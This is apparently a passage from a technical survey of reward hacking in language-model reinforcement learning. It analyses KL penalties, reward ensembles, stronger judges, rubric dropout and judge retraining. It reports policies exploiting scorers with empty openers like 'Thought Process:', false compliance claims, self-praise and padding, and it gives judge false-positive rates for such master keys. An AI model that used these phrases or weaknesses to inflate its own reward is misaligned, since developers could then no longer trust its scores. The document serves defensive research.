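Suppose the reference model writes a phrase once in 10,000 responses and the phrase earns a bonus of 0.5, as in the main runs with a planted bias. With β at 0.1, the odds of the phrase grow by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, and it appears in about 1.5% of responses. Halving β to 0.05 squares that factor to about 22,000, and the phrase appears in about 69% of responses. The table also covers smaller bonuses and other values of β, including the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*.

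| β | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 0.05 | Bonus of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 0.04 | 96% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | Practically all | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| 0.001 | Practically all | Practically all | 69% |

The phrase appears in half of all responses when β equals $\Delta/\ln(1/p_0)$, which is 0.054 for the bonus of 0.5. A modest increase in β from that value makes the phrase rare, and a modest decrease makes it nearly universal.

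### Why a short opener is cheap

Suppose a policy always uses the phrase but otherwise writes exactly as the reference model does when it uses that phrase. Each of the policy's responses is then 10,000 times as probable as under the reference model, so the divergence is ln(10,000), or 9.2 *nats* (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). This is the total for a response of any length, because the rest of the text adds nothing to the divergence.

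When β is 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.92 in units of reward. This exceeds the bonus of 0.5, so the best policy uses the phrase only occasionally. When β is 0.001, the penalty is 0.009, far below the bonus.

The KL penalty for adopting a phrase depends on how rare the phrase is in the reference model. Short openers made of ordinary words are seldom very rare. For example, three words that each had a 1-in-20 chance of coming next would form a phrase with a probability of 1 in 8,000. The penalty for a long disclaimer can be just as small if the reference model has already memorized it.

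GRPO weakens the penalty further, because the exponent depends on the difference in advantage instead of the raw bonus. In groups of eight whose scores would otherwise tie, the average advantage of responses with the phrase is about 2 points higher than that of responses without it, however small the bonus. With β at 0.1, this raises the exponent from 5 to about 20, which would put the phrase in nearly every response. Real differences in quality within the group reduce this effect.

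The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran long enough, but not how fast it would get there. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the penalty has no effect. It opposes the phrase more strongly only as the phrase becomes more common.

### Two runs that had the penalty

Zhao and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient that started at 0.01. The divergence surged, but the penalty didn't stop their policy from collapsing to writing "Thought Process:" and nothing else.

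A rough calculation shows why the penalty was too small. If a policy switches to one fixed output in a share $\alpha$ of its responses, and the reference model writes that output with a much smaller probability $q$, the divergence is approximately $\alpha \ln(\alpha/q)$. Here $\alpha$ was 0.94. Even if the reference model wrote the bare opener only once in a million responses, the divergence would be about 13 nats, and the penalty would be 0.13. The judge passed about 90% of the collapsed policy's responses, so the switch increased the policy's reward net of the penalty as long as honest attempts passed less than about 77% of the time. The run also normalized its rewards, which probably made the penalty even smaller relative to the reward. The penalty may still have delayed the collapse, since there was no matching run without one for comparison.

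Wang, Shi and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001 in their experiment where claims of compliance spread during the run that started from supervised fine-tuning. Under stricter grading, responses flagged for these claims lost about 0.57 of reward each. If the claims had added even a tenth of that amount to the reward, the gain would have offset the penalty for 57 nats of divergence, enough for a passage that the reference model would almost never write.

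The choice of reference model may have reduced the KL penalty for making the claims. If the reference was the policy after supervised fine-tuning, it may already have made them sometimes. If it made them in one response out of 20, making them every time would add only 3 nats of KL divergence. A penalty relative to that model would also make the claims harder to train away later.

The run that started from distillation used the same reinforcement learning settings and produced almost no such claims, so the penalty can't explain the difference between the two runs.

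### What a stronger penalty costs

The best comparison of KL coefficients comes from a setting where a program scores the responses. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on requests with added constraints, such as a limit on repeated words. The reward was the share of constraints that the response satisfied, regardless of whether it answered the request.

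The policies learned to satisfy the constraints by leaving out the answer. One prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function and said not to repeat any word more than five times. The trained policy replied only "config", which satisfied the constraint. With β at 0.001, average constraint satisfaction across five model setups rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100. Response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

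Yoon and colleagues then varied β from 0 to 0.05 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and compared the results with those from CALIF, their own change to the reward.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 |
| Standard reward, β = 0.001 | 41.44 | 2.16 |
| Standard reward, β = 0.05 | 23.00 | 3.98 |
| CALIF, β = 0.001 | 28.78 | 4.01 |

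A KL coefficient of 0.05 restored the original quality and stopped the policy from exploiting the reward, but mostly because the policy learned very little. Its gain in constraint satisfaction fell from 19.22 points to 0.78.

This is a bigger loss than the formula predicts. With β at 0.05, satisfying every constraint should multiply a response's odds by $e^{20}$, so the optimal policy would almost always succeed on any prompt where the starting model sometimes did. The benchmark may test constraints unlike those in training, which would explain part of the shortfall. The rest is probably because a strong penalty slows training so much that the policy never gets near the optimum. In that case, the penalty would also keep a phrase below the frequency in the first table, but by slowing training, which also makes the policy worse at satisfying constraints.

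CALIF measures how probable a response would be if the request had come without its constraints. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them, and the average log-probabilities per token of the two answers set a range. A response inside the range earns a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint, a response below it earns only the standard reward, and a response above it earns nothing. CALIF improved constraint satisfaction and largely preserved quality even without a KL penalty.

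The upper limit is there because the policy can game likelihood too. When the policy was simply rewarded for likely text, its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became full of repetition, and quality fell to 1.91.

CALIF might do little against an added phrase. "Config" is a very improbable answer to a request for an explanation, but one self-certifying sentence hardly changes the average over a 500-token answer. The exploit in these experiments removed content, so the experiments are better evidence of the penalty's drawbacks than of how well it suppresses padding.

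### How much divergence is safe?

The idea that a policy should stay close to its starting point got much of its empirical support from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and trained policies against the smaller ones. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score followed

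$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the smaller reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls, while the score that the policy trains on keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve this curve. When they varied the penalty's coefficient, the large model's score at any given divergence stayed the same. The penalty only stopped the policy earlier along the curve, as ending the run sooner would have done. It also raised the training score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

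That widening makes sense if the penalty favors the changes that add the most reward per nat. A stock phrase that adds 0.5 reward and uses 9.2 nats can add more per nat than a real improvement in reasoning, which may require changes throughout the answer. Gao and colleagues similarly note that tiny, well-targeted changes can substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, in methods that learn directly from comparisons, models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length.

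Better data allows more divergence, but not much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true improvement that a policy can get from $M$ comparisons and a divergence of $K$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses, and $p$ is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. Beyond $K = \ln(1+2pM)$, more divergence can't raise the limit. In tests with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in performance.

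Even if every response were relevant to every prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support only 13.3 nats, and ten times as many would add 2.3. A phrase that adds 9.2 nats of KL divergence is within the 13.3-nat limit, so a developer who follows this rule could still end up with the phrase in every answer. The model behind the rule assumes that the true qualities of different responses are independent, so it doesn't account for a feature that thousands of responses share.

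### Heavy-tailed errors and bounded scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail much more badly than this when the errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. Some policies then achieve an average reward as high as you like, with a divergence as close to zero as you like, but are no more useful than the starting model.

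A policy can raise its average reward with little divergence by very rarely writing a response that gets an extremely high reward. Suppose the reference model has a 1-in-10-million chance of writing a response that the scorer mistakenly rewards with a million. A policy that writes it once in 100,000 responses raises its average reward by about 10, for a divergence of less than 0.0001 nats. A heavy-tailed reward distribution always has higher rewards further out, so the policy can keep making the exploit rarer and its reward higher.

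A judge whose score runs from 0 to 1 does not meet this assumption, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. Because no single response can gain more than 1, a policy can raise its average by 0.1 only if it changes at least a tenth of its responses. Pinsker's inequality then limits the gain to $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, which is about 0.007 at 0.0001 nats. At 9.2 nats the limit is above 1, so it no longer constrains the score. A bounded score therefore prevents large gains at near-zero KL divergence, but a policy can still learn an empty phrase if the phrase adds more reward than KL penalty.

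Reward models have no such built-in bound, so Kwa and colleagues tested two of them and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that would get unusually high rewards from Starling 7B-alpha. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but the log of its probability under the starting model was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

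They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β toward zero raises quality without limit. A judge's capped score doesn't meet these conditions either, because it can't distinguish between answers that all deserve full marks. Independence also fails when a bare opener replaces the answer, but it is more plausible when a closing line is added to an otherwise unchanged answer. If independence held, the optimal policy would add the line and improve the answer too, so the only damage would be padding.

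### A brake, an alarm and the option of neither

Always writing the best sequence found in the failed search for high-reward token sequences would add about 1,340 nats of KL divergence, roughly 145 times as much as the phrase in the example. Even with β at 0.001, the penalty would be 1.34, more than the whole range of a judge that scores from 0 to 1. A weak penalty can therefore stop a policy from settling on one long string of gibberish, but it would not prevent a bare "{" or a fluent sentence of self-praise.

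The divergence can also help detect these phrases. It clearly shows a collapse into bare openers, but a phrase added to a long answer raises the average very little, since 9.2 nats spread over 500 tokens is less than 0.02 per token. Nearly all of that divergence comes from the phrase's own tokens, so a developer who averaged the log-ratio between policy and reference model separately for each short run of words, instead of over whole responses, should find the phrase among the highest averages. The penalty calculation already produces these ratios, so the check would take little extra work.

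Some researchers train without the penalty. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in every experiment except the one that tested it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, also left it out when they trained a small GPT-2 model to reach a target number by arithmetic. They had found that a strong penalty impeded learning and a weak one let performance drop. When trained against a learned reward model without the penalty, the policy improved for about 2,500 steps, then fell below its starting accuracy as it found outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

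One proposed alternative to a KL penalty restricts the policy to words that are reasonably likely at each point under the reference model. This might stop a phrase that begins with a very unlikely word, which a KL penalty would allow while penalizing it only once. It would not stop a phrase in which each word is fairly likely given the words before it, even if the whole phrase is rare.

These examples show that training without the penalty is an accepted choice, but not how common it has become. Dropping the penalty also saves computation, because the reference model no longer has to process every response. For a short phrase with a sizable bonus, a coefficient of 0.001 is already close to no penalty, so a developer who lowers it to zero mainly loses the record of how far the policy has moved. Running the reference model on a small sample of responses at each checkpoint would preserve that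 record with much less computation.

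## Do reward ensembles and stronger judges prevent them?

A KL penalty discourages a policy from adopting a phrase but doesn't change the scorer's preference for it. Developers use reward ensembles and stronger judges to reduce that preference. Both can make reward hacking less severe, but an ensemble can't remove a bonus that all its members give. A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers also isn't always better at giving low scores to empty ones.

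### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose that $k$ scorers give a response the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$. The usual ways to combine them are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar{r} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})^2$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement between the scorers counts against a response. A variant subtracts the standard deviation instead of the variance.

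In this example, three scorers each give an answer 0.4. The policy then adds a phrase that raises only the first scorer's reward, by 0.5, so the scores become 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The table shows how much of the bonus reaches the policy, compared with when all three scorers favor the phrase.

| Rule | Only one scorer favors the phrase | All three favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.17 | +0.50 |
| Minimum | 0 | +0.50 |
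| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | +0.14 | +0.50 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.07 | +0.50 |

No rule helps in the second case, because the scorers agree and there is no disagreement to penalize.

The variance rule is especially weak against small bonuses because the variance shrinks with the square of the bonus. Cancelling a bonus of 0.5 in one scorer would take a $\lambda$ of 3, and a bonus of 0.05 would take 30. The minimum score can also rise when only one scorer rewards the phrase. If the scores start at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the phrase adds 0.5 to the lowest, the minimum rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

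Taking the minimum score across an ensemble also requires the reward models to score on a common scale, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. Two reward models can agree on every comparison while one scores all responses to a prompt 3 points lower, and the minimum for that prompt is then always the lower model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this by adding a training term that kept the scores for each pair close to zero.

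How much the 0.17 bonus left after averaging matters depends on the training method. In a GRPO group whose scores otherwise tie, it produces the same advantage as the full 0.5 bonus. With a KL penalty and β at 0.05, the optimal policy would use a phrase that originally appeared in one in 10,000 responses in about 0.3% of responses, compared with 69% under the full bonus.

### Five reward models instead of one

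Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label the better response in pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained five small reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

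The first experiment used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. Compared with a single small reward model, the ensembles improved the large model's final score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, choosing from more responses eventually lowered the large model's score when the ensemble's scores were combined by the mean, but not by the minimum or the variance rule.

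In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance rule reduced this decline but didn't end it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 ended it without noticeably worsening the final policy. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.2, which did noticeably worsen the final policy.

These results probably overstate how well an ensemble can prevent these phrases. The wrong labels were random, so they didn't favor any particular wording. Human comparisons can favor a particular wording, and five reward models trained on the same comparisons could all learn that preference.

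Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and varied the models more. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, again changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 models scored almost the same in ordinary tests. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 16 summaries, two models with the same pretraining agreed only 57% of the time, and two with different pretraining only 40%.

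That extra disagreement made the ensembles more useful. Each scorer picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared the result with the starting policy's summaries. A single reward model's picks won 85.3% of comparisons. Picks based on the mean score of five reward models won 87.3% when the models shared their pretraining and 90.0% when they didn't. Using the minimum score instead of the mean did slightly worse, at 88.3% for the more diverse ensemble.

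The ensembles did not stop the policy from learning formulaic answers. In reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of its answers became lists when it trained against the mean of five separately pretrained reward models, and the same happened when it trained against three of those models individually. Lists made up only about 8% of the responses in the comparisons and were about as common among rejected responses as among preferred ones. The odds-ratio formula would therefore give lists a weight near zero, so frequency alone doesn't explain the preference for lists.

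Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the policy toward text unlike anything in the comparisons, where all the reward models made the same mistakes. They found similar changes in other tasks. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, and lost many of their numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. A list is a format rather than a phrase, but an ensemble would also fail to remove a preference for a phrase if all its reward models shared it. The researchers showed these changes only for the mean. Training with the other two reward models apparently produced fewer lists, so a stricter rule than the mean might have limited the lists.

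Adding scorers to an ensemble has limited value because averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose each scorer's bonus for a phrase is a shared amount $b$ plus an independent error with standard deviation $s$. The average over $k$ scorers is then $b$ plus an error with standard deviation $s/\sqrt{k}$. Using five scorers instead of one reduces the error by 55%, and using a hundred reduces it by 90%, but $b$ stays the same. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

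Sharing one network among ensemble members reduces the compute needed but may also make their errors more alike. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate reward models with one network with three output layers. This worked better than a single reward model, but all three outputs depend on the same internal features, so they would probably give high scores to many of the same phrases.

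### Votes, reasoning and larger judges

A developer with only one AI judge can ask it for several verdicts. Zhao and colleagues had four judges reason step by step before each verdict, and took the majority of each judge's five verdicts. The table compares false positive rates on their ten master keys with and without this procedure. The averages cover all five test sets.

| Judge | Average, one direct verdict | Average, reasoning and five votes | GSM8K, one direct verdict | GSM8K, reasoning and five votes |
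|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 50.9% | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 40.4% | 12.8% | 87.6% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 69.4% | 83.4% | 96.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 41.5% | 79.1% | 77.9% |

Three of the four judges improved on average, but none became safe. Qwen2.5-7B had been one of the more robust judges, but it now accepted almost any master key on grade-school arithmetic.

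Voting reduces errors only when a judge usually rejects the opener. The majority of five verdicts accepts an opener less than 1% of the time if each verdict has a 10% chance of accepting it, but 99% of the time if each has a 90% chance. GPT-4o's repeated grades in Su's experiment almost always matched, so a vote would have changed very little.

Voting alone can't explain why Qwen2.5-7B's false positive rate rose so much, so the reasoning probably caused most of the increase. It may have led the judge to solve the problem itself and ignore the response, as Zhao and colleagues suspect large judges do. This would explain why the increase was largest on the easiest mathematics. The rate rose from 22.1% to 51.6% on the harder MATH problems, but only from 3.9% to 4.2% on the AIME competition problems, which a model of this size can rarely solve. The experiment changed the prompt and the number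 of votes together, so it can't confirm this explanation.

Larger judges weren't consistently safer either. Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 judges with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false positive rate on master keys, but its verdicts on normal responses barely agreed with people's (a kappa of 0.10). False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion, although agreement with people was the same at 14, 32 and 72 billion (a kappa of 0.88).

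The researchers tentatively suggest that the smallest judge compares the texts literally, the next two match them too loosely, the mid-sized judges compare answers precisely, and the largest tend to solve the question themselves.

### A better judge for the same rubric

A stronger judge helped much more in experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. In their medical and scientific runs, they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other training settings the same. A panel of the three reference models, which come from different companies, graded the responses but did not influence training.

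Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. They call this the exploitation rate.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
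| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score (0.214 before training) | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Training larger policies against the weak judge did not help. The exploitation rates of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies on medical questions also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

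Language models sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36.0% of cases, the training judge accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, it credited the answer with something the answer didn't state, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

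An empty phrase could cause the second or third type of error. An outline can name the right topic without supplying the content, and a self-certification can lead a judge to assume content that isn't there. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't count how many errors involved such phrases. An ensemble of the two judges would be useless if they made mistakes on the same answers, but the similar proportions don't show that they did.

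Even an accurate judge will reward padding, such as a needless disclaimer, if the rubric gives credit for it. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel usually preferred the trained policy's answers when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers when it graded without it. Training raised the panel's rubric-free rating for completeness from 4.56 to 5.63 on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

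The rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% rewarded the absence of faults. With the stronger training judge, rubric-free overall quality still fell, but by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

However, the rubric-free ratings depend on the panel's prompt, which included instructions to penalize padding and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller preference for the original policy.

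### Changing the criteria at every step

A developer can also keep a single judge and vary the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly omits part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The researchers describe this as an implicit ensemble that needs no extra judge calls.

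GPT-4o-mini was the judge for training the Qwen3 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, checked them every 20 steps. Without dropout, responses late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy on two benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, best score | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best score | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
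|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best scores, but it slowed the decline that followed. Dropping 60% of the criteria was too much, and the late HealthBench-Hard score fell to 27.7. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses in a group produced an even lower score, 27.0.

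The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. In the only setting that Yang and colleagues repeated, a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, two runs with half the criteria dropped had late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, while the run without dropout scored 23.2. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to chance, though it also comes from a single run.

Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates, because a phrase can still be rewarded under a copy that wasn't dropped. If two criteria both require a disclaimer and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together. They report scores late in training that were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with independent dropout. The 2.8-point gain comes from a setting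 they ran twice, and the other pair of runs favored independent dropout by 1.1 points.

It is less clear why dropout works. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria and a disclaimer meets one of them. With half the criteria dropped, the disclaimer earns 0.2 in the steps that include its criterion and nothing in the others, so it still earns 0.1 on average. Yang and colleagues show that, in general, dropout changes the expected advantages only by a common factor before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. They suggest, but only as an intuition, that the extra randomness slows the learning of any shortcut that depends on one criterion.

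If they are right, dropout should work better against disclaimers than against self-certifications. A self-certification such as "The response meets the rubric criteria" could make the judge grade every criterion more generously, so it would raise the score whichever criteria dropout left in. According to the researchers' analysis, dropout adds the least noise to responses that gain a little on many criteria.

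### Which differences between scorers help?

Reward ensembles help a little when their members differ only in fine-tuning seed, and more when they differ in pretraining. Judges from different developers can differ greatly on one phrase and hardly at all on another. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of the AIME problems and General-Verifier on 0.1%, so requiring both to accept it would have blocked it almost completely. But they accepted "Thought process:" on 82.3% and 87.0% of the same problems, respectively, so both must have accepted it on at least 69.3%.

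The same data are more encouraging for an ensemble of GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4, although each judge alone accepted at least one key on more than a third of the problems in at least one test set. A unanimous panel can't accept a master key more often than its strictest member does. For these three judges, that limit is at most 15.2% for each of the ten keys on each of the five test sets. A policy would still benefit from a key that works 15% of the time on problems it almost never solves, and requiring unanimity also rejects more correct answers.

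Models from different companies can still share errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judgments of their three-model panel with those of medical experts, who marked criteria as met or unmet. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the three models scored 79.7, 80.6 and 80.9, and their unanimous verdict scored 80.5. Combining them was no better than using the best one alone, although disagreement among the experts may limit how high any score can be.

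Scorers that work differently or have different instructions may disagree in more useful ways. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo usually preferred responses with an affirmative tone, while ArmoRM usually preferred responses without one. In the medical run, removing the rubric reversed the preference of the same three models. Adding a judge without a rubric could therefore help more than adding a third judge with the same rubric, but none of these studies trained a policy against such a mixture.

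A developer who already suspects a phrase can run the removal test on each candidate scorer and build an ensemble with at least one that gives the phrase no bonus. Taking the minimum of the members' scores then blocks most or all of the reward for that phrase, as long as the scores are on a common scale. The policy can still find another phrase that raises every member's score, so the developer would have to repeat the test as training continues.

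## Which changes to the scorer or to earlier training remove them?

A developer can repair a single scorer by changing its training data, its criteria, the material it reads or how its judgments are combined, whereas adding more scorers leaves each one's preferences in place. Another option is to start reinforcement learning from a policy that rarely writes the phrase. Many of these changes appear to work when researchers test them on a fixed set of responses, but fewer have been tested during reinforcement learning, when the policy can learn ways around them.

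### Training data for the scorer

Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on examples of empty responses so that it would stop accepting bare openers. They began with 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B had marked YES or NO against a reference answer. For 20,000 of these examples, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence and labeled that sentence NO. One such sentence was only a statement that the mode, median and average of some donations had to be found. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000 examples and called the results Master-RM. None of the ten master keys they used for testing appeared in the added examples.

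| Judge based on Qwen2.5-7B | Average false positive rate | Worst false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the 160,000 answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuned with the 20,000 openers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement in the average came from the ordinary answers, but the openers made more difference to the worst case, which matters more in training. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't a dependable repair, because the judge that Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned for accuracy became much more likely to accept "{". Adding the openers did little harm to normal grading, as agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without.

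The added examples are all beginnings of solutions. Zhao and colleagues leave closing phrases, such as claims to have verified the work, to future research. Their examples also teach the judge to reject a response that contains only an opener, which is different from teaching it to ignore an opener before a complete but wrong answer. The test used ten fixed keys, while a policy can produce thousands of wordings in one training run.

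*RRM* adds comparisons to the reward model's training data. Liu, Xiong and colleagues paired responses to a prompt with responses to other prompts and labeled the on-topic response as preferred. They also paired off-topic responses with each other and labeled those pairs as ties. Stock phrases then appear in rejected responses as well as preferred ones.

The earlier example of a phrase in 30% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses shows the effect. About 25% of all responses contain the phrase. Suppose that training adds two pairs for every original one, matching the preferred response and the rejected response each against a random off-topic response. The phrase appears only in the winner with a combined weight of 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.375, and only in the loser with a weight of 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.375. The new pairs are therefore neutral about the phrase, and they dilute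 the old evidence:

$$w = \ln\frac{0.24+0.375}{0.14+0.375} \approx 0.18$$

The weight was 0.54 before. More added pairs would bring it closer to zero.

This should work less well for phrases that belong to one topic. For example, advice to see a doctor is common in medical answers and rare elsewhere, so it would appear almost entirely in the winning responses of the pairs added for medical questions. A reward model that takes the prompt into account could then learn to reward the advice on every medical question, even when it isn't needed.

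### Criteria against known phrases

The simplest change to a rubric is to add a criterion against the phrase. *AdvancedIF* added two criteria to every rubric after its policy learned to write "all instructions are followed". One required the response to be clean, without artifacts such as very wordy self-evaluation, and the other required it to be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. Because the reward was all or nothing, a response that failed either criterion received no reward.

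They also trained the judge in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning on experts' verdicts and explanations for about 5,000 prompts produced about two-thirds of the gain in its F1 score. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the judge for matching the experts on about 14,000 more prompts, produced the rest. They say that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is a comparison of example responses with and without the criteria, so the size of the effect is unknown.

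The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes similar rules for an open-weight model from Moonshot. On open-ended tasks, the model compared pairs of its own responses using written rules. One rule forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question. Another targets any sentence that explains why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request. Instruction-following tasks have a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed the instructions.

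The report lists these rules but gives no measurement of their effect. It does note that, along with empty self-description, they penalize hedges such as "I might be wrong". The model may then sound too certain when the answer is unclear and the reader needs the hedge.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues found two kinds of praise in high-scoring responses and wrote instructions for a detector to catch both. The detector checks whether the first sentence praises the user's question and whether any part of the text praises the response itself. If it finds either, the whole score becomes zero. "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" passes because it praises the subject, not the question. The researchers say the penalty ended the reward spikes that had cut earlier runs short, but they give no figures.

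A zero score can deter a phrase even if the detector often misses it. Suppose an answer scores $R$ without the phrase and $R+\delta$ with it, and the detector catches the phrase with probability $d$. Adding the phrase lowers the expected reward when

$$(1-d)(R+\delta) < R, \quad\text{or}\quad d > \frac{\delta}{R+\delta}$$

If an answer earns a reward of 0.6 and a phrase adds 0.06, the detector only has to catch 1 phrase in 11 to cancel the gain. If the answer earns 0.3 and the phrase adds 0.5, the detector has to catch more than 62%. The penalty is therefore weakest when the policy gains the most from adding the phrase.

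The calculation assumes that misses are random, and they usually aren't. This detector checks only the first sentence for praise of the question, so it would miss a compliment in the second sentence every time. GRPO would then reinforce responses that put the compliment there.

### Can rules cover phrases nobody has found yet?

A rule written after an exploit covers only the exploit that prompted it. Two alternatives are to write a more general rule or to let the rubric change as the policy does. Ryu and colleagues tested both while training Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions. GPT-5.4, without access to the rubric, then compared each trained policy's answers with the original model's.

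The general rule added two criteria to every rubric, that every part of the answer should be necessary and that every claim should be correct. The updating method, OnlineRubrics, compares responses from the current policy and a control policy at every training step and writes new criteria based on the differences. A third variant gave more weight to the existing criteria that penalize faults.

| Reward | Win rate against the original model | Average length in characters |
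|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric reward | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on criteria against faults | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 10.6% | 8,736 |

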